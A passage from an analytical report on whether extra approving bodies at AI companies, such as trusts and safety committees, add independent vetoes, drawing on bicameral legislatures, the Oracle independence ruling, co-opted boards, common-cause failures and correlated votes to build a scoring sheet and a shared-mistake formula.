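To test whether controlling a veto institution makes a coalition more likely to form, the study compared 430 governments with all the other coalitions that the parties could have formed, about 320,000 in total. It also scored each institution on how much it restricts a government, using features such as whether it can dismiss the government and whether the government can dissolve it. A coalition that controlled a restrictive institution was 2.5 times as likely to form as an otherwise similar coalition that did not. The figure fell to 1.8 once the analysis accounted for which parties were already in office and which had made agreements before the election. Control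 made no clear difference for the more permissive institutions, those of Germany and Australia.

Giannetti and colleagues found a similar tendency in their data on 12 European countries. Governments with a majority in both chambers were more common where the second chamber was strong.

Part of the similarity between chambers is deliberate, because politicians choose coalition partners who will give them a majority in the second chamber. The veto may still have value, since a party brought into government for this reason can demand concessions. A company that fills a trust with people who already agree with management need not concede anything.

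To study the loss of power, Ganghof and Eppner examined the eight countries that had a strong veto institution other than a court or president. Seven of these institutions were second chambers. The eighth was a rule in Finland that let one third of the members of parliament delay a law until after the next election. The congruence score in the table is the average share of possible coalitions that had a majority in both institutions or in neither, so a score of 1 means the two never differed in this respect.

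| Country | Congruence | Type of institution | What happened to the veto by 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgium | 0.97 | Restrictive | Lost in 1995 |
| Italy | 0.96 | Restrictive | Kept |
| Netherlands | 0.93 | Restrictive | Kept |
| Sweden | 0.91 | Restrictive | Chamber abolished in 1970 |
| Japan | 0.90 | Restrictive | Kept |
| Australia | 0.76 | Permissive | Kept |
| Finland | 0.75 | Restrictive | Lost in the late 1980s |
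| Germany | 0.71 | Permissive | Kept |

Finland fits the theory best, because its veto was restrictive and the minority that held it often differed from the government. Sweden also fits, despite its high average score, because the second chamber gave the Social Democrats extra seats, which affected who could govern. Their opponents wanted to abolish the chamber, and the Social Democrats eventually agreed as part of a wider deal on the electoral system. Belgium fits poorly. Its chambers were almost identical, and the Senate lost its veto when the country reorganised along federal lines.

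Germany and Australia show that a body can differ from the government for decades and keep its power. Ganghof and Eppner think this is because their second chambers leave room for agreement. An Australian government can look for different partners in the Senate on each issue. In Germany, each state must cast its votes as a block, so a state whose governing parties disagree can't simply follow a national party line. But both countries are federations with constitutions that are hard to amend, which may also explain why their second chambers survived. With only eight cases, it is hard to tell.

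Public acceptance is another possible explanation. *Rethinking Bicameral Strength* (2013), by the political scientist Meg Russell, adds it to Lijphart's two questions, because members may not dare to refuse a bill if they think the public will reject their right to do so. Canada's appointed Senate has a full veto over laws but is widely believed to hold back from using it. A company trust with clear legal powers could be just as hesitant if employees and investors did not accept its authority.

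Mueller and colleagues tried to measure the acceptance of 14 second chambers, ten of which had faced attempts at abolition or major reform in recent decades. Because the researchers used those attempts as evidence of low acceptance, their scores can't show that acceptance protects a chamber from reform. They then combined power, membership and acceptance into one index and compared 29 rich democracies. Stronger second chambers were associated with less state intervention in the economy and more regional autonomy, but not with greater institutional inertia. This is some evidence against the view that a strong second veto generally slows change, although a broad index across countries tests this much less directly than the German votes do.

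### Why two similar chambers may still be useful

Testa writes in *Bicameralism* that a second chamber that represents the same voters is "at best irrelevant" in models based only on preferences. Those models assume that everyone knows what a policy will do. In practice, legislators make mistakes, and a second chamber with the same aims can catch some of them.

A second chamber can correct what the lower house missed, and the lower house may draft a bill more carefully when it expects another body to examine it. Tsebelis and Money argued that even a chamber without a full veto can win concessions by delaying a bill when the lower house is in a hurry. A few weeks' delay may be expensive enough for a company about to launch a product that it would make concessions too.

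Two chambers can also collect more information than one. Testa describes a 2001 model by James Rogers in which each chamber assesses the circumstances itself, then shares what it has learned with the other. This helps them pass better laws, even when their aims don't conflict. In another model, by Iaryczower and colleagues, members of the second chamber know little about a bill's quality but can see how many members of the lower house supported it. They can improve decisions by rejecting bills that passed narrowly. A trust could use a board's votes in the same way if the board reported the vote count, such as four to three, and not just that it had approved a release.

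Similar chambers may even resist outside pressure better than divided ones. Winning over two chambers to pass a new law costs a lobby more than winning over one. But Testa found that this advantage shrinks when the chambers are ideologically opposed, because electoral incentives can then help lobbies succeed. Her comparison of corruption across countries was consistent with this. So more disagreement between approving bodies is not always better.

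Careful revision does not seem to require elected members either. Mueller and colleagues asked an expert on parliamentary debate to rate the quality of deliberation in their 14 second chambers. Only those of Ireland, Switzerland and the United Kingdom received a high rating, and of these, voters directly elect only the Swiss chamber. The ratings were one person's judgement, based on general features of each chamber rather than a reading of all their debates.

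All these benefits depend on the second body doing its own work. If a trust reads only the summary that the board read, and has two days to respond, it is unlikely to find what the board missed. A delay is useful only if someone uses the time to learn something. Testa notes that when legislators are short of time, having to pass a bill through two chambers can make them more vulnerable to lobbies.

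### How far this carries over to companies

The absorption rule applies to companies as much as to parliaments, but the evidence carries over less easily, because companies have no parties, elections or public votes.

Parties make it fairly easy to tell which legislators will vote together, but an analyst can't predict a director's vote on a safety framework that way. Directors are also free of party discipline, so a board and a trust that usually agree may still split on an unusual decision. An analyst should therefore be less confident that one body absorbs the other than König could be about the two German chambers.

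Elections can make two chambers become more different without anyone planning it. German voters tend to turn against the national government in state elections, so the governing parties had a majority in the Bundesrat for only nine of the 35 years from 1970 to 2005. A trust that selects its own new members and also elects the directors has no comparable process. If the two bodies start out alike, they may stay alike for much longer than two chambers would. Preventing them from becoming more alike is therefore a separate design problem.

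The lack of public votes affects behaviour as well as measurement. Manow and Burkhart assume that governments compromise early because voters punish them for visible failures. A CEO whose draft is rejected in a private meeting can revise it without outsiders knowing, and so has less reason to make concessions in advance. Outsiders see only the final approval, which looks the same whether the trust demanded major changes or none.

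A company could fix part of this by publishing what management first proposed, what the approving bodies accepted and whether each body's consent was required. Decisions on which a trust is only consulted could then serve as a control group, like the bills on which the Bundesrat could only object. But the German study covered nearly 2,000 bills, and a company may amend its safety framework only a few times a year. Collecting enough cases would take a long time, and the members of the board and the trust would probably have changed by then.

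## Finding out how alike the approving bodies are

Company directors and trustees have no party labels or public voting records, so an analyst has to use other evidence to judge how alike they are. A director whom a company calls "independent" can still agree with the CEO about everything, because the word usually means only that the director has no financial or family tie to the company or its CEO.

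Checking appointments, overlapping membership, money, information and culture gives a better idea of how alike the approving bodies are. A lawsuit about the software company Oracle shows why the usual definition of independence is too narrow.

### The Oracle committee

In January 2001 four members of Oracle's board sold shares in the company. The CEO, Larry Ellison, sold about $894 million worth. On March 1 Oracle announced that its quarterly profit would miss its forecast, and the share price fell 21% in a day. Shareholders sued the four on the company's behalf, accusing them of trading on inside information.

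A board can take control of such a suit by handing the decision to a committee of directors who have no stake in it. Oracle chose two Stanford University professors who had joined the board after the sales. Joseph Grundfest taught law and had been a commissioner of the Securities and Exchange Commission, and Hector Garcia-Molina chaired the computer science department. The committee's lawyers interviewed 70 witnesses, and its 1,110-page report concluded that Oracle should drop the case.

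The professors looked independent. Both had tenure, neither had to raise money for Stanford, and they had offered to give up their committee fees of $250 an hour if the court objected to them. But the judge, Leo Strine, in *In re Oracle Corp. Derivative Litigation* (2003), refused to end the suit, because the shareholders' lawyers had found ties that the committee's report mostly left out:

- Michael Boskin, one of the four sellers, was also a Stanford professor. He had taught Grundfest, and they both sat on the steering committee of a Stanford research institute.
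- Donald Lucas, another seller, chaired the institute's advisory board. He had given Stanford $4.1 million, and a family foundation that he chaired had given $11.7 million.
- Ellison's medical foundation had paid or pledged Stanford nearly $10 million, and he had discussed funding a scholarship programme there with a proposed budget of $170 million.

Lucas, with some help from Boskin, had also recruited both professors to Oracle's board.

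The committee argued that directors lack independence only if someone dominates and controls them. Strine responded with the example of two rich, strong-willed brothers on a board. Neither needs the other's money, but nobody sensible would let one investigate the other. "Homo sapiens is not merely homo economicus," he wrote, and directors also care about their friends, their colleagues and their standing in the institutions they belong to.

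Strine did not find that the professors were biased. He thought Grundfest might even have been tougher on his old teacher than a stranger would have been. But the committee had to prove its independence, and anyone in Grundfest's position would have had these connections on his mind. The shareholders later lost the case itself, and the Delaware Supreme Court (2005) upheld the judgment. So a committee that fails a test of independence may still reach a conclusion that the courts accept.

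The professors also had a harder task than most approving bodies. Strine remarked that it is easier to refuse a colleague's request than to accuse one of serious wrongdoing. A trustee who votes against loosening a safety framework is only refusing a request, so ties like those at Stanford may matter less.

### What the legal label means now

Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, has since made it harder to challenge a director's independence. Under Section 144 of the state's corporation law, as amended in 2025 and published by Counsel Stack, courts must presume that a listed company's director is disinterested if the board has found the director independent under stock exchange rules. Challenging that presumption requires "substantial and particularized facts". Nomination by someone with an interest in a transaction is not, by itself, evidence against the director.

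The Delaware Supreme Court upheld the changes to Section 144 in February 2026 (Micheletti, Parker and Rosenello, 2026, *New Day, New Rules*). In June, the Court of Chancery issued the first ruling on the presumption, in a dispute over a grant of shares to a company's founder. The shareholder pointed to directors who sat on other boards with the founder, shared investments with him and had other business ties to him. The court held that these ties were not significant enough to overcome the presumption (Simmerman, Sorrels and colleagues, 2026, *Delaware Court of Chancery Interprets New Section 144 and Applies Heightened Presumption*).

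The Council of Institutional Investors, which represents pension funds and other large shareholders, had opposed the presumption. In a letter quoted in Barton's *Delaware law changes parameters for transactions* (2025), the council objected that judgments of independence under stock exchange rules generally rely on what directors choose to disclose in questionnaires, so they can miss conflicts that directors leave out.

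The presumption is meant to reduce lawsuits and may be reasonable for that purpose. But directors' legal independence is weak evidence that a board would ever refuse the CEO.

### Who appoints the members

The first step is to draw an arrow to each member from whoever selected that person and from whoever can renew or remove them. The next is to follow the arrows back to where they begin. For example, a founder might choose five trustees, who elect most of the directors, who then pick three of their number as a safety committee. Three different parties made these appointments, but the arrows all lead back to the founder.

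People tend to select those who agree with them, and members who want another term have a reason to please whoever decides whether they get one. The charter, the bylaws, the trust agreement and any contracts with investors set out the formal powers to appoint and reappoint members. Informal influence is harder to trace. A CEO with no formal role may still suggest candidates, so the company's disclosures about how it found each new member are worth reading.

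Shivdasani and Yermack (1999), in *CEO Involvement in the Selection of New Board Members*, studied 766 appointments of outside directors at Fortune 500 companies in the mid-1990s. Companies appointed fewer independent directors and more "gray" ones, meaning outsiders with conflicts of interest, when the CEO sat on the nominating committee or there was no such committee. Share prices also reacted less favourably to the appointment of independent directors when the CEO had helped choose them, which suggests that investors expected less from them.

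American stock exchanges adopted rules in 2002 that required a majority of independent directors and reduced the CEO's part in nominations. Coles, Daniel and Naveen (2014), in *Co-opted Boards*, doubted that this was enough, because CEOs still approve the list of candidates and shareholders nearly always elect everyone on it. They called directors "co-opted" if they had joined the board after the CEO took office, and measured the co-opted share of each board:

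co-option = number of co-opted directors ÷ size of the board

In about 1,500 large and medium-sized American companies from 1996 to 2010, on average 69% of directors were independent and 47% were co-opted. The two shares were almost unrelated, with a correlation of −0.07.

CEOs are more likely to lose their jobs after poor share returns. This link was almost two thirds weaker when co-option was one standard deviation (32 percentage points) above average, and it nearly disappeared on fully co-opted boards, where every director had joined after the CEO took office. The same increase in co-option went with 7% higher CEO pay, about $345,000 more a year, and 3% more capital spending, although the spending result did not hold under one alternative method. The share of independent directors explained little of this, but the share who were independent and had joined the board before the CEO took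 office did seem to matter.

One objection is that successful CEOs stay longer, so more directors join during their time in office. Coles and colleagues removed the part of co-option that a CEO's years in office could explain, and still found much the same pattern. They also used the 2002 rules as a natural experiment, with broadly similar results. Companies without an independent majority complied by adding new directors, all of whom were co-opted by definition. A reform intended to make boards more independent therefore also increased the share of directors who owed their seats partly to the current CEO. One weakness in the evidence on dismissals is that the study counted every CEO who left before the age of 60 as dismissed, because companies rarely admit to firing a CEO.

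Research on clawbacks is closer to the subject of safety frameworks. A clawback provision lets a company recover pay from its executives in certain circumstances, so adopting one may hurt management later. *Not clawing the hand that feeds you* reports that boards with more co-opted directors were less likely to adopt a clawback provision, especially when the company was more likely to have to use it.

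*The bright side of co-opted boards* links co-option to more innovation, because managers who are less afraid of dismissal can take more risks. This is compatible with the unfavourable findings, because a friendly board gives the CEO more freedom. A cautious CEO could use that freedom to delay a launch despite pressure from investors, but if the CEO wants to loosen the safety framework, a friendly board is less likely to refuse.

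Anyone can calculate co-option from a list of appointment dates. But the measure is of little use at a company whose founder has always been the CEO. Every other director joined later, so co-option is at its maximum no matter who chose them. At such a company, an analyst has to rely on the arrows instead.

### Members who sit on both bodies

Suppose a board of seven and a trust of five each decide by majority vote, and three of the trustees are also directors. If those three vote for a loosening on the board and do not change their minds, they can pass it on the trust without the other two trustees. If only two trustees were directors, the other three could still refuse, though they would hear the board's reasoning from colleagues who had already accepted it.

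Overlap can also strengthen a veto. Suppose the board approves a loosening by four votes to three, and the three who lost are the members it shares with the trust. If they have a majority on the trust, they can block the loosening there. So besides the number of shared members, it matters how they tend to vote on the first body and whether they have a majority on the second.

Each member matters more in a very small body. Grundfest was one of two members of the Oracle committee, and Strine ruled that his ties alone were enough to deny its request. But small size can help a safety committee. If it has two members, a majority requires both, so one who is willing to refuse can block a loosening even if the other always agrees with management.

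Lists of members are usually public, but they may leave out people who attend without a vote. A CEO who sits in on every meeting of a trust can influence it without being a trustee, and minutes or committee charters may mention the CEO's attendance. Researchers have paid much less attention to overlap between two bodies in the same company than to directors who serve on several companies' boards. One indirect clue comes from the clawback research, which found that the link between co-option and not having a clawback was stronger when at least one co-opted director sat on the committee that sets executives' pay.

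### Who gains money

If a loosening would let the company release a valuable model, members who own shares have a reason to approve it. Two bodies are more alike in this respect if the members of both would gain. The analyst should look at fees, shares and options, and at business between the company and the members' other employers. Even a fixed fee matters if it is a large part of a member's income and management can influence whether they keep their seat.

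Stock exchange rules are a poor guide to how alike the approving bodies are. Swan and Forsberg (2014) point out that American exchanges require directors to be independent of management, but do not treat a large shareholding as a barrier to independence. That makes sense if the aim is to protect shareholders from a careless or greedy CEO, since a large shareholder has good reason to watch the CEO. But the shareholder and the CEO may want the same thing when the decision is whether to release a model.

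Australia's stock exchange also asks for independence from large shareholders. Swan and Forsberg found that Australian companies performed worse after independent directors replaced gray ones, and that the gray directors had made better acquisition decisions. People with money at stake may pay closer attention, so removing every financial interest from an approving body could make it less competent as well as less biased.

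Gifts can matter as much as pay. Strine cited two earlier Delaware cases in which courts doubted a university president's independence, one after a $25 million gift from a company's chief and the other after a $10 million pledge. In a third case, gifts of over $1 million to a president's university were not enough to raise that doubt. Many people qualified to judge AI risks work at universities or non-profits, some of which receive money from AI companies or their founders.

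This check should also cover the body's own budget. Trustees who must ask management for money to hire an expert may not get a second opinion when they most need one. Listed companies disclose directors' pay, shareholdings and significant dealings with the company, first in the prospectus and then every year. But a trust's budget may appear only in the trust agreement, if anywhere.

### Who supplies the information

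Suppose a board would release a model if the chance of a serious accident were below 5%, and a trust would insist on less than 2%. Management reports a chance of 1%, so both approve. A more thorough test would have given an estimate of 3%, and the trust would have refused. The trust's stricter limit makes no difference here unless someone shows it that result.

Oracle's directors had very unequal information. Ellison and the finance chief regularly saw internal projections of the quarter's revenue. Lucas apparently received mostly past results, even though he chaired the board's finance and audit committee.

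Members with good contacts may learn things that are not in the briefing. Fogel, Ma and Morck mapped more than 12 million connections among over 300,000 directors and executives of listed American companies between 1998 and 2009. They suggest that powerful independent directors are better at detecting a CEO's mistakes, perhaps because they have more information and people take their warnings more seriously. A trustee who knows researchers outside the company might hear about a dangerous capability that the company's tests missed.

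The body that differs most from management may also know the least. Fracassi and Tate, in *External Networking*, note that CEOs may be reluctant to share private information with independent directors and more open with friends. Management might give shorter briefings to a trust that often refuses approval, unless the trust has a right to demand documents and question staff.

Who appoints the people who write the briefings also matters. Kim and Lu (2016), in *Are Executive Suite Independence and Board Independence Interrelated?*, found that when regulation made boards more independent, CEOs became more closely connected to their top executives, through new appointments and existing friendships. This did not happen at companies where the CEO's social ties with independent directors increased instead, so one kind of connection seems to substitute for the other. Directors get much of their information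 from those executives, so a more independent board may be reading reports from a management team that is less likely to disagree with the CEO.

The best evidence for this check is the papers each body received. Shareholders of a Delaware company who have a proper purpose can ask to inspect materials given to the board for its decisions, which are on the list of records that Counsel Stack reproduces. But the list covers the company's board and its committees, so outsiders may have no right to see what a separate trust received.

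### Shared employers, friends and beliefs

In *It Pays to Have Friends*, Hwang and Kim (2009) examined Fortune 100 companies from 1996 to 2005. By the conventional definition, 87% of the boards were independent. The figure fell to 62% when they also counted social ties between directors and the CEO, so more than a quarter of the conventionally independent boards failed the stricter test. Boards that met both standards paid their CEOs less and tied the CEO's pay and job more closely to the company's performance.

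Fracassi and Tate found that ties between directors and the CEO were associated with lower company valuations and worse acquisitions, mainly at companies whose shareholders had weak rights. The ties could be harmless if they only helped CEOs find competent directors quickly, but in that case valuations should not have been lower.

For AI companies, the members' beliefs may matter more than their friendships. Two people who have never met may both think that a careful company must stay at the frontier because a less careful one would otherwise take its place. They would probably accept the same loosening for that reason, even if neither owned shares. Likewise, two people who think AI companies are moving recklessly fast would probably both refuse it. The studies of social ties did not measure such beliefs, so the evidence for this part of the check is weaker.

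An analyst can compare members' past employers, research funders, the open letters they have signed and what they wrote before they joined. Statements from before they joined are more useful than later ones, since people often defend an organisation after joining it. Some overlap is hard to avoid because the field of AI safety is small, and a rule against all shared employers and funders would exclude many of the people who can understand a technical risk report.

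Strine's remark that Grundfest might have been tougher on Boskin also applies to approving bodies, because a tie shows that two people may influence each other but not always in which direction. Strine also insisted that independence depends on the decision. Two trustees who once worked for the same cloud computing company might disagree about biological weapons, but they might both be too relaxed about a policy that affects that company's sales.

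### What a record of approvals can show

Some approving bodies have never refused anything. Ellison was the sole director of his medical foundation and could veto any grant, although a board of scientists reviewed the applications. By 2003 he had not used his veto. Perhaps he agreed with every choice the scientists made, or perhaps they avoided projects they expected him to reject. The political scientist Carl Friedrich called the second possibility "anticipated reactions". The concessions German governments made when the opposition controlled the Bundesrat are another example.

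In the earlier example of a company with four bodies, the safety committee would never refuse anything either, because management proposes only what the committee will accept. A committee that wanted exactly what management wants would have the same record, even though its veto would make no difference.

A short record is weak evidence even if management never adjusted a proposal. Only loosenings should count, because approving corrections and stricter rules doesn't show whether a body would refuse a loosening. A trust that has approved all ten loosenings it has seen could still be fairly independent, since a trust that refuses 26% of them would approve ten in a row about one time in 20 (0.74^10 ≈ 0.05).

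Other records help to separate likeness from anticipated reactions:

- **Amended and withdrawn proposals.** If management's first draft was much looser than the version it submitted, it may have expected a refusal. The change could also have been due to new test results or legal advice, and a clever manager might start with an extreme draft in order to appear to compromise. The strongest evidence is a proposal that the board had already accepted and that management changed or dropped after the trust objected.
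- **Requests for data.** Members who ask for another test, or consult their own expert, are doing more than signing. But if they always approve the original proposal afterwards, the requests show that they are careful and not that they want something different. A request is more informative if the answer led to a change.
- **Recorded dissents.** A vote of three to two shows that the members do not all think alike, and that replacing one of them could change the result. The lack of dissents shows less, because many boards settle their disagreements before they vote.

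If none of these ever happens over many difficult decisions, the more likely explanation is that the bodies are alike. They may also be inattentive, which would make the extra approval just as useless.

Outsiders can see little of this evidence. A Delaware shareholder with a proper purpose can inspect minutes of board and committee meetings, but the company may require confidentiality and black out passages unrelated to the request. To get emails, the shareholder must prove a "compelling need" with "clear and convincing evidence", as Micheletti and colleagues explain. An executive who wants to know whether the trust would accept a proposal is likely to ask by email or telephone, so minutes are less likely than emails to reveal anticipated reactions. A regulator or an outside reviewer with full access could learn much more.

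### A scoring sheet

The sheet compares two bodies for one kind of decision, such as raising a capability threshold. A higher score means the bodies are more alike.

| Check | 0 points | 1 point | 2 points | Where to look |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appointers | Different people select, renew and remove the members | Someone has part of this power over both bodies | The arrows lead back to the same person or group, or one body chooses the other | Charter, bylaws, trust agreement, contracts with investors |
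| Shared members | None | Some, but too few to decide the extra body's vote | Enough to decide the extra body's vote | Lists of members, committee charters, minutes |
| Money | The members of at most one body would gain | A few members of both would gain, or have received smaller benefits | Most members of both would gain, or management controls the extra body's budget | Prospectus, annual disclosures, trust agreement |
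| Information | The extra body has its own experts and can demand data | It gets the same briefing but can question staff | It gets only management's briefing | Safety framework, board papers |
| Culture | Mostly different employers, funders, friends and public views | Several in common | Most members have close ties or the same views on the decision | CVs, grant records, earlier writing |

**How to use it**

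1. Compare the extra body with each body whose consent the decision already needs, and keep the highest total. A copy of any one of them adds no veto.
2. If a fact is unknown, calculate the total once with 0 and once with 2, and report the range.
3. Treat a total of 0 to 3 as a separate veto and 7 to 10 as the same veto. From 4 to 6, work out the consequences both ways. These limits are rules of thumb, since the research gives no exact weights.
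4. If shared members can decide the extra body's vote, count one veto on any change they support, whatever the total.
5. If the extra body has stopped or tightened a similar loosening that the others had accepted, count it as separate for that kind of decision. Do not change the total because of a record without refusals.
6. Check separately whether the extra body is stricter. A low score can also belong to a body that is more permissive than the others.

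The Oracle committee can serve as a test case if we compare its two members, both professors, with the four directors they investigated. It gets 2 points for appointers, because two of the four directors had recruited both members, and 0 for shared members. It gets 1 for money, because Lucas had given Stanford's law school $50,000, about half of it for Grundfest's research, after Grundfest made a speech at his request. It gets 0 for information, because it had its own lawyers and wide access to documents and witnesses, and 2 for culture. The total of 5 is in the uncertain range, which fits Strine's ruling that there was reasonable doubt about the committee's independence but no proof of bias.

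## Estimating how much protection an extra signature adds

The strictness scale used to count vetoes assumes that each body knows what a policy will do. Real bodies make mistakes, and if the board and the trust make the same mistake, the trust's signature adds no protection on that occasion, however different their aims are. To estimate how much protection a signature adds, an analyst also needs to know how often the bodies make the same mistake.

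### A formula for shared mistakes

Suppose management proposes a harmful loosening, one that every approving body would refuse if it understood the consequences. Each body approves it by mistake with probability q. With probability c, all the bodies share one judgement, perhaps because they read the same briefing. Otherwise each judges independently.

A harmful loosening can then pass in two ways. The bodies may share a judgement that happens to be wrong, which has probability cq. Or they may judge independently and all be wrong, which has probability (1 − c)q^n for n bodies. The chance that all n approve is the sum:

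cq + (1 − c)q^n

The number c is also the correlation between any two bodies' decisions. If an approval counts as 1 and a refusal as 0, each body's decision has an average of q and a variance of q(1 − q). The product of two decisions is 1 if both bodies approve and 0 otherwise, so its average is cq + (1 − c)q^2. Subtracting q^2, the product of the two averages, leaves a covariance of cq(1 − q). Dividing this by the variance gives a correlation of c.

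The table shows how often a harmful loosening passes if q = 0.4. The inputs are illustrative and do not describe any particular company.

| Number of bodies | Independent (c = 0) | c = 0.5 | c = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 16% | 28% | 37.6% |
| 3 | 6.4% | 23.2% | 36.6% |
| 10 | 0.01% | 20.0% | 36.0% |

At c = 0.9, the bodies share a judgement 90% of the time, and that judgement is wrong 40% of the time, so the chance that they are all wrong can't fall below 36%, however many signatures are required. With just one of these bodies and one independent body that is also wrong 40% of the time, the chance that both are wrong is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%.

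Improving one body can also add more protection than adding others. If c = 0.5, a single body that approves only 20% of harmful loosenings protects as well as an unlimited number of bodies that each approve 40%.

The formula also gives the share of harmful loosenings that a second body would stop after the first had let them through. To stop one, the second body has to judge both independently and correctly, so the share is (1 − c)(1 − q). With q = 0.4, that is 60% for an independent body (c = 0), 30% at c = 0.5 and 6% at c = 0.9. For the same values of c, a third body stops 60%, 17% and 2.6% of what the first two let through. When c is above zero, the third body stops a smaller share than the second because two wrong approvals are evidence that the bodies share a judgement, in which case the third will make the same mistake.

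### Separate work with the same mistakes

Even when the bodies have no members, employers or friends in common, c may not be close to zero. Software engineers once assumed a similar independence when they tried to make critical systems safer by having separate teams write the same program and comparing the outputs. Swedish State Railways, for example, used two programs to control signals around Gothenburg, and the lights turned red if their outputs differed. An error could put a train in danger only if both programs contained it, just as a harmful loosening passes only if every approving body accepts it.

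*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program that used radar data to decide whether to launch a missile interceptor. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass 200 trial cases before Knight and Leveson ran it on a million random ones.

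Six of the programs never failed, and another 17 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 of the million cases. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) calculates that there would have been about 127 such cases if the failures had been independent. In two cases, eight programs failed at once.

About half of the faults involved two or more programs, and in a preliminary analysis every shared fault involved students from both universities. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which can give a different answer when a computer rounds its numbers. The student with the most experience in this kind of programming made several of the same mistakes as the others. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem are harder, so people make mistakes in the same places even when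 they work alone. They warned that they had tested only one small problem, and that their result did not make the technique useless.

In a follow-up, Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) concluded that minor differences in how the programmers worked would do little to reduce shared faults. Similarly, giving a trust its own office and meeting schedule probably won't prevent it from making the board's mistakes. A score of zero on the likeness scoring sheet does not mean c is zero, because even strangers can find the same question difficult.

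### Common causes in nuclear plants

A nuclear power plant has several emergency diesel generators in case one fails to start. Engineers call it a "common-cause failure" when a single cause disables two or more of them. *The International Common Cause Failure Data Exchange (ICDE) Project* (Chatri, Azhar and colleagues, 2026) describes a database of 2,197 events in which one cause affected several similar parts of a plant. In 173 of them, every redundant part failed.

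The main cause of these complete failures was human action in design or operation, not faulty manufacturing. Workers follow the same procedure for every generator in a group, and often the same people do the work, so one mistake can disable the whole group. Chatri and colleagues therefore recommend having different people carry out tests and maintenance. For failures that affected only one part, the database gives only a total for comparison, so 173 out of 2,197 is not an estimate of c.

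The same can happen at an AI company if one policy team writes the briefing for every approving body.

### Juries whose votes are correlated

Condorcet's jury theorem, from 1785, applies to jurors who vote independently and are each more likely to be right than wrong. The chance that the majority is right approaches certainty as the jury grows. Krishna Ladha showed in 1992 that this still holds if the average correlation between votes is small enough. It fails if the correlation stays high. With q = 0.4 and c = 0.5, even an enormous jury would be wrong 20% of the time.

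*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine AI models from seven model families. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39. Their majority vote was right 72% of the time, compared with about 94% expected from independent models with the same individual accuracy. The best single model was right 71.8% of the time. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with an expected 0.02% if they had been independent.

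Kohli converts the correlation c among k voters into an effective number of independent votes, k/(1 + (k − 1)c). By this formula, the nine models counted as about 2.2 independent votes, and three approving bodies with c = 0.9 count as 1.07. The formula comes from the statistics of averages, so it is only a rough guide when all the bodies must approve.

Unanimous approval can be weaker evidence than it seems. In *When Consensus Acquits*, Dewan applies this idea to the Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish court, whose rules required acquittal in a capital case if the judges voted unanimously to convict. Dewan assumes that with some probability a powerful outsider has captured the whole court, which then always convicts. A single dissent shows that the court was not captured, so a conviction with one dissent can be better evidence of guilt than a unanimous one.

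Suppose a trust has five trustees, each 70% likely to judge a release correctly, and there is a 10% chance that management controls all their votes. Under the formula, a four-to-one vote in favour is about 13 times as likely if the release is safe as if it is dangerous, but a unanimous vote in favour is only about 2.5 times as likely. Without any risk of control, the unanimous vote would be 69 times as likely. However, the model treats all cases as equally difficult. Many proposals are obviously harmless, and independent trustees would approve those unanimously too, so the result is no reason to reject every unanimous approval.

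### Putting a range on c

We can think of c as the fraction of a body's wrong approvals that come from judgements all the bodies share. If one body approves harmful loosenings with probability q, these shared judgements account for cq of that probability.

Nuclear engineers use a very similar quantity, the "beta factor". A risk handbook from the American nuclear regulator, the NRC, describes it as the share of a component's failures that come from a cause affecting its entire group. Most analysts now prefer more detailed models, but the NRC notes that the beta factor can still help when information is limited.

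An analyst with access to a company's records could also estimate c from past mistakes, including near misses and approvals that members later regretted. For each mistake, the analyst would check whether the cause affected every approving body or only one. A test that nobody ran would affect all of them, while a trustee's failure to read an appendix would affect only the trust. If six out of ten mistakes had a shared cause, the best estimate of c would be 0.6, but with so few cases, a standard 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.26 to 0.88.

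How often a failure spreads depends heavily on its cause. *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often failures in American nuclear plants spread to other components. Its starting estimates are two to three times the general figure for failures with environmental causes, such as fire or extreme temperatures, and about half the general figure for faults inside a component. Such estimates are becoming harder to make, according to the paper, because recorded common-cause failures fell from about 33 a year in 1997–2001 to about three a year in 2017–2020. A single company will certainly have trouble collecting enough cases if a whole industry does.

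A clean record cannot prove that c is small. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli make a similar point about programs that must almost never fail. They argue that testing cannot show that such programs fail independently, and they do not think the other arguments for independence are strong enough to replace a test. The most important mistakes by a board and a trust should also be very rare.

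Comparisons with other groups can help set the lower end of the range. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that human forecasters' errors typically have correlations of 0.1 to 0.3, and it found an average of 0.77 among three AI models. Errors are probably more correlated among directors and trustees who read the same briefing than among forecasters who find their own information. The comparison is loose because forecasting studies measure the size of errors on many questions, while an approving body answers yes or no to a few.

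The figures for AI models matter directly if the board and the trust both use AI to check a risk report. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more alike when models came from the same developer and when they were more accurate. Choosing different models helps somewhat. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026), pairing different model families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 for one type of error detector.

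If no record of past mistakes is available, the scoring sheet can suggest a starting range. These are guesses to make the calculation possible:

| Score for likeness | Suggested range for c | Harmful loosenings a second body would stop, with q = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | 0.1 to 0.4 | 36% to 54% |
| 4 to 6 | 0.3 to 0.7 | 18% to 42% |
| 7 to 10 | 0.6 to 0.95 | 3% to 24% |

The information check deserves extra weight. If two bodies both depend on management's briefing, c is close to 1 for any danger the briefing leaves out, even if they score zero on every other check.

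If q also varies, from 0.2 to 0.6, the middle range for a score of 5 widens to between 12% and 56%. This range is too wide to settle whether the company should add the body, but it rules out the claim that the body would stop nearly everything.

### When an extra signer makes the others worse

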